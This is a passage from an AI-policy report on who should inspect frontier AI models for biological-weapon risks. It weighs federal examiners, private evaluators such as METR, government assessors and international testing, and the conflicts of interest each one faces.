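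The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but gives nobody the power to check that countries comply. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The argument had some merit, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI inspectors would face a similar difficulty, since a model that helps a vaccine researcher may give an attacker the same answers. But they would have the advantage of being able to test directly what the model would tell an attacker.

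### Federal examiners inside AI companies

The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows openly from nuclear and bank inspection. The copy that the Washington Sun posted names no author. The hazard levels described earlier also draw on laboratory biosafety levels, and the agencies that write the hazard levels would test them against real incidents.

Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. While a model was still being developed, they would check whether its safeguards matched its hazard level. Their remit would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories and watch production.

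This would suit biology well. Laboratory studies of novices take too long to fit into a 30-day window before release, but examiners who saw a model early could start one sooner. They would also notice if a company quietly dropped a biological test.

The proposal does not say what the examiners would tell Congress or publish. Without a rule on this, the examiners could have excellent access while the public stays uninformed, as with the bank examiners. The simplest fix would be to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two-version report.

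Each person with access also adds a risk of leaks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when access meant for an outside contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Examiners who worked on the company's premises and took nothing away would pose less risk than a dozen outside firms with remote logins.

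### The dispute over outside evaluators

Until Congress creates such examiners, private groups do most of the outside checking. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with these groups, despite questions about the science and the field's independence. Those questions had become a political dispute by September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies.

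Much of the criticism concerned METR, the research group that produced the time horizons described earlier and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Critics pointed to people at METR with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and have put a lot of both into reducing risks from AI. They also noted that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

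METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small, and people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

The pool of qualified people is small. Conrad Stosz, for example, helped write both the Carnegie study of SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes third-party assessment. A rule that excluded everyone with a past employer, spouse or co-author in the industry might leave very few people who could do the work, and even fewer who also understood virology.

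Critics of METR complain that it is too close to AI companies, which would tempt an evaluator to understate risks, and that it belongs to a movement worried about AI, which would tempt one to overstate them. Neither complaint shows that a particular finding is wrong. A legislator can learn more by asking whether a second team with different funders and views got the same result from the same test.

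An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to models. If the developer can deny access to its next model, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Developers would have less influence if the law guaranteed access, and if evaluators could publish everything except hazardous details without the company's approval.

Auditors face more pressure when the companies they audit pay them, particularly when they have few potential clients. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual independent audit of large developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also require licensed verifiers for a top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies. If three verifiers shared those five clients as evenly as possible and charged equal fees, losing one client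 would cost a verifier at least half its income from this work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had hundreds of other clients when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, but Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half for services other than auditing. A regulator could reduce the pressure by collecting fees from every developer and choosing the auditors itself.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, describes talks between leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it but generally can't opt out, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves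 its rules. An AI body without compulsory membership and government oversight would be closer to a trade association.

Other candidates have different weaknesses. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and are used to handling secrets, but Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and miss security flaws. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Competitors would have reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them and steal ideas. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

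### Government assessors

Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government body doesn't need developers to hire or pay it. But it has other loyalties, so legislators should question it as closely as they would a private assessor.

A department that promotes an industry may not want to find that the industry's products are dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of this conflict. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies compete. The Select Agent Program has a similar conflict. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the program was not fully independent, because the departments that run it also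 own some of the laboratories it inspects.

Presidents can put pressure on assessors too. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent. CAISI has much less protection. Its director answers to an administration that wants to win a race with China and would not welcome a finding that a popular American model had crossed a biological threshold. A fixed term for the director and a right to send findings to Congress without prior approval would help, though courts might not uphold strict limits on dismissal.

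An assessor that is short of staff can also lose some of its independent judgment, because it comes to rely on the companies for methods and explanations. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was measuring. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so unfilled jobs would make it more likely that a model was released before its test was finished. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, and recommends public consultation as a protection.

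Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' own evaluations, assessments by qualified third parties, and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Industry would contribute expertise from the start, but governments would keep authority over the requirements. This arrangement is reasonable because each of the three assessors could catch the others' mistakes, but only if they are free to disagree in front of Congress.

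So far the government has been more open with companies than with legislators and the public. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported in September that the White House had shared outlines of its voluntary framework for reviewing models with a handful of technology companies, but had not published the specifics. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Publishing the rules of a review reveals far less than publishing its questions, so biosecurity is a poor excuse for withholding the rules.

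Congress could also build its own ability to judge the evidence. On 7 December, Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a joint committee on AI with members from both chambers and parties, and cited the committee that Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep that committee "fully and currently informed", so a small group of legislators saw secret material year after year and learned to understand it. But critics came to see it as a champion of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A new committee would be safer if its members changed regularly and it had a duty to publish unclassified findings.

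### Models that American inspectors can't reach

An examiner working inside every leading American AI company would still know little about models built elsewhere, and Congress can't send inspectors to a Chinese laboratory. *After Mythos*, a national security plan from the AI policy institute IAPS, puts China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier and says that monitoring the gap will take sustained intelligence collection.

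Tests of American models can therefore give early warning about foreign ones. If an American model crossed a biological threshold in March 2027 and the gap was still seven to eight months, a Chinese model might match it in October or November. The gap may be shorter by then, and the gap in biology may differ from the average, so testers would need to check. But a committee could use those months to strengthen DNA screening or outbreak detection, which would work wherever a model was made.

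Some evidence about Chinese policy is already public. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a Chinese standards body, includes principles for grading AI risks and comes with an English translation. American assessors can compare those grades with their own, though the document doesn't include scores for any Chinese model. Joint tests on harmless tasks would be a modest next step and would show whether the two countries' testers mean the same thing by "dangerous".

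Other countries have the same problem with American companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in British regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute still relies on the companies' consent for access. Allied testers could agree to share results, so that a country would still have some information if a company refused it access.

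Downloadable models are in one respect the easiest to inspect. Once a developer has published the weights, testers in any country can examine the model on their own secure computers, without permission, and measure what it can do with its safeguards removed. But they can't see who else is using it. Websites that host models could report how often people download the few that worry testers, but copies also spread privately. A national testing body should therefore have permanent funding and staff to test every major downloadable model, including foreign ones, within days of its release.

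Academic biological tools are harder to track because there are so many, and a four-person laboratory is too small to justify resident examiners. Funding agencies could reach many of these tools by asking grant applicants whether they plan to train a model on data from dangerous pathogens, and by requiring a short review before any such model is released. Select Agent inspectors already visit laboratories that work with such pathogens, and Congress could authorise them to ask about models too. A university abroad with no American funding would escape both checks, although American testers could still examine any tool it made public.
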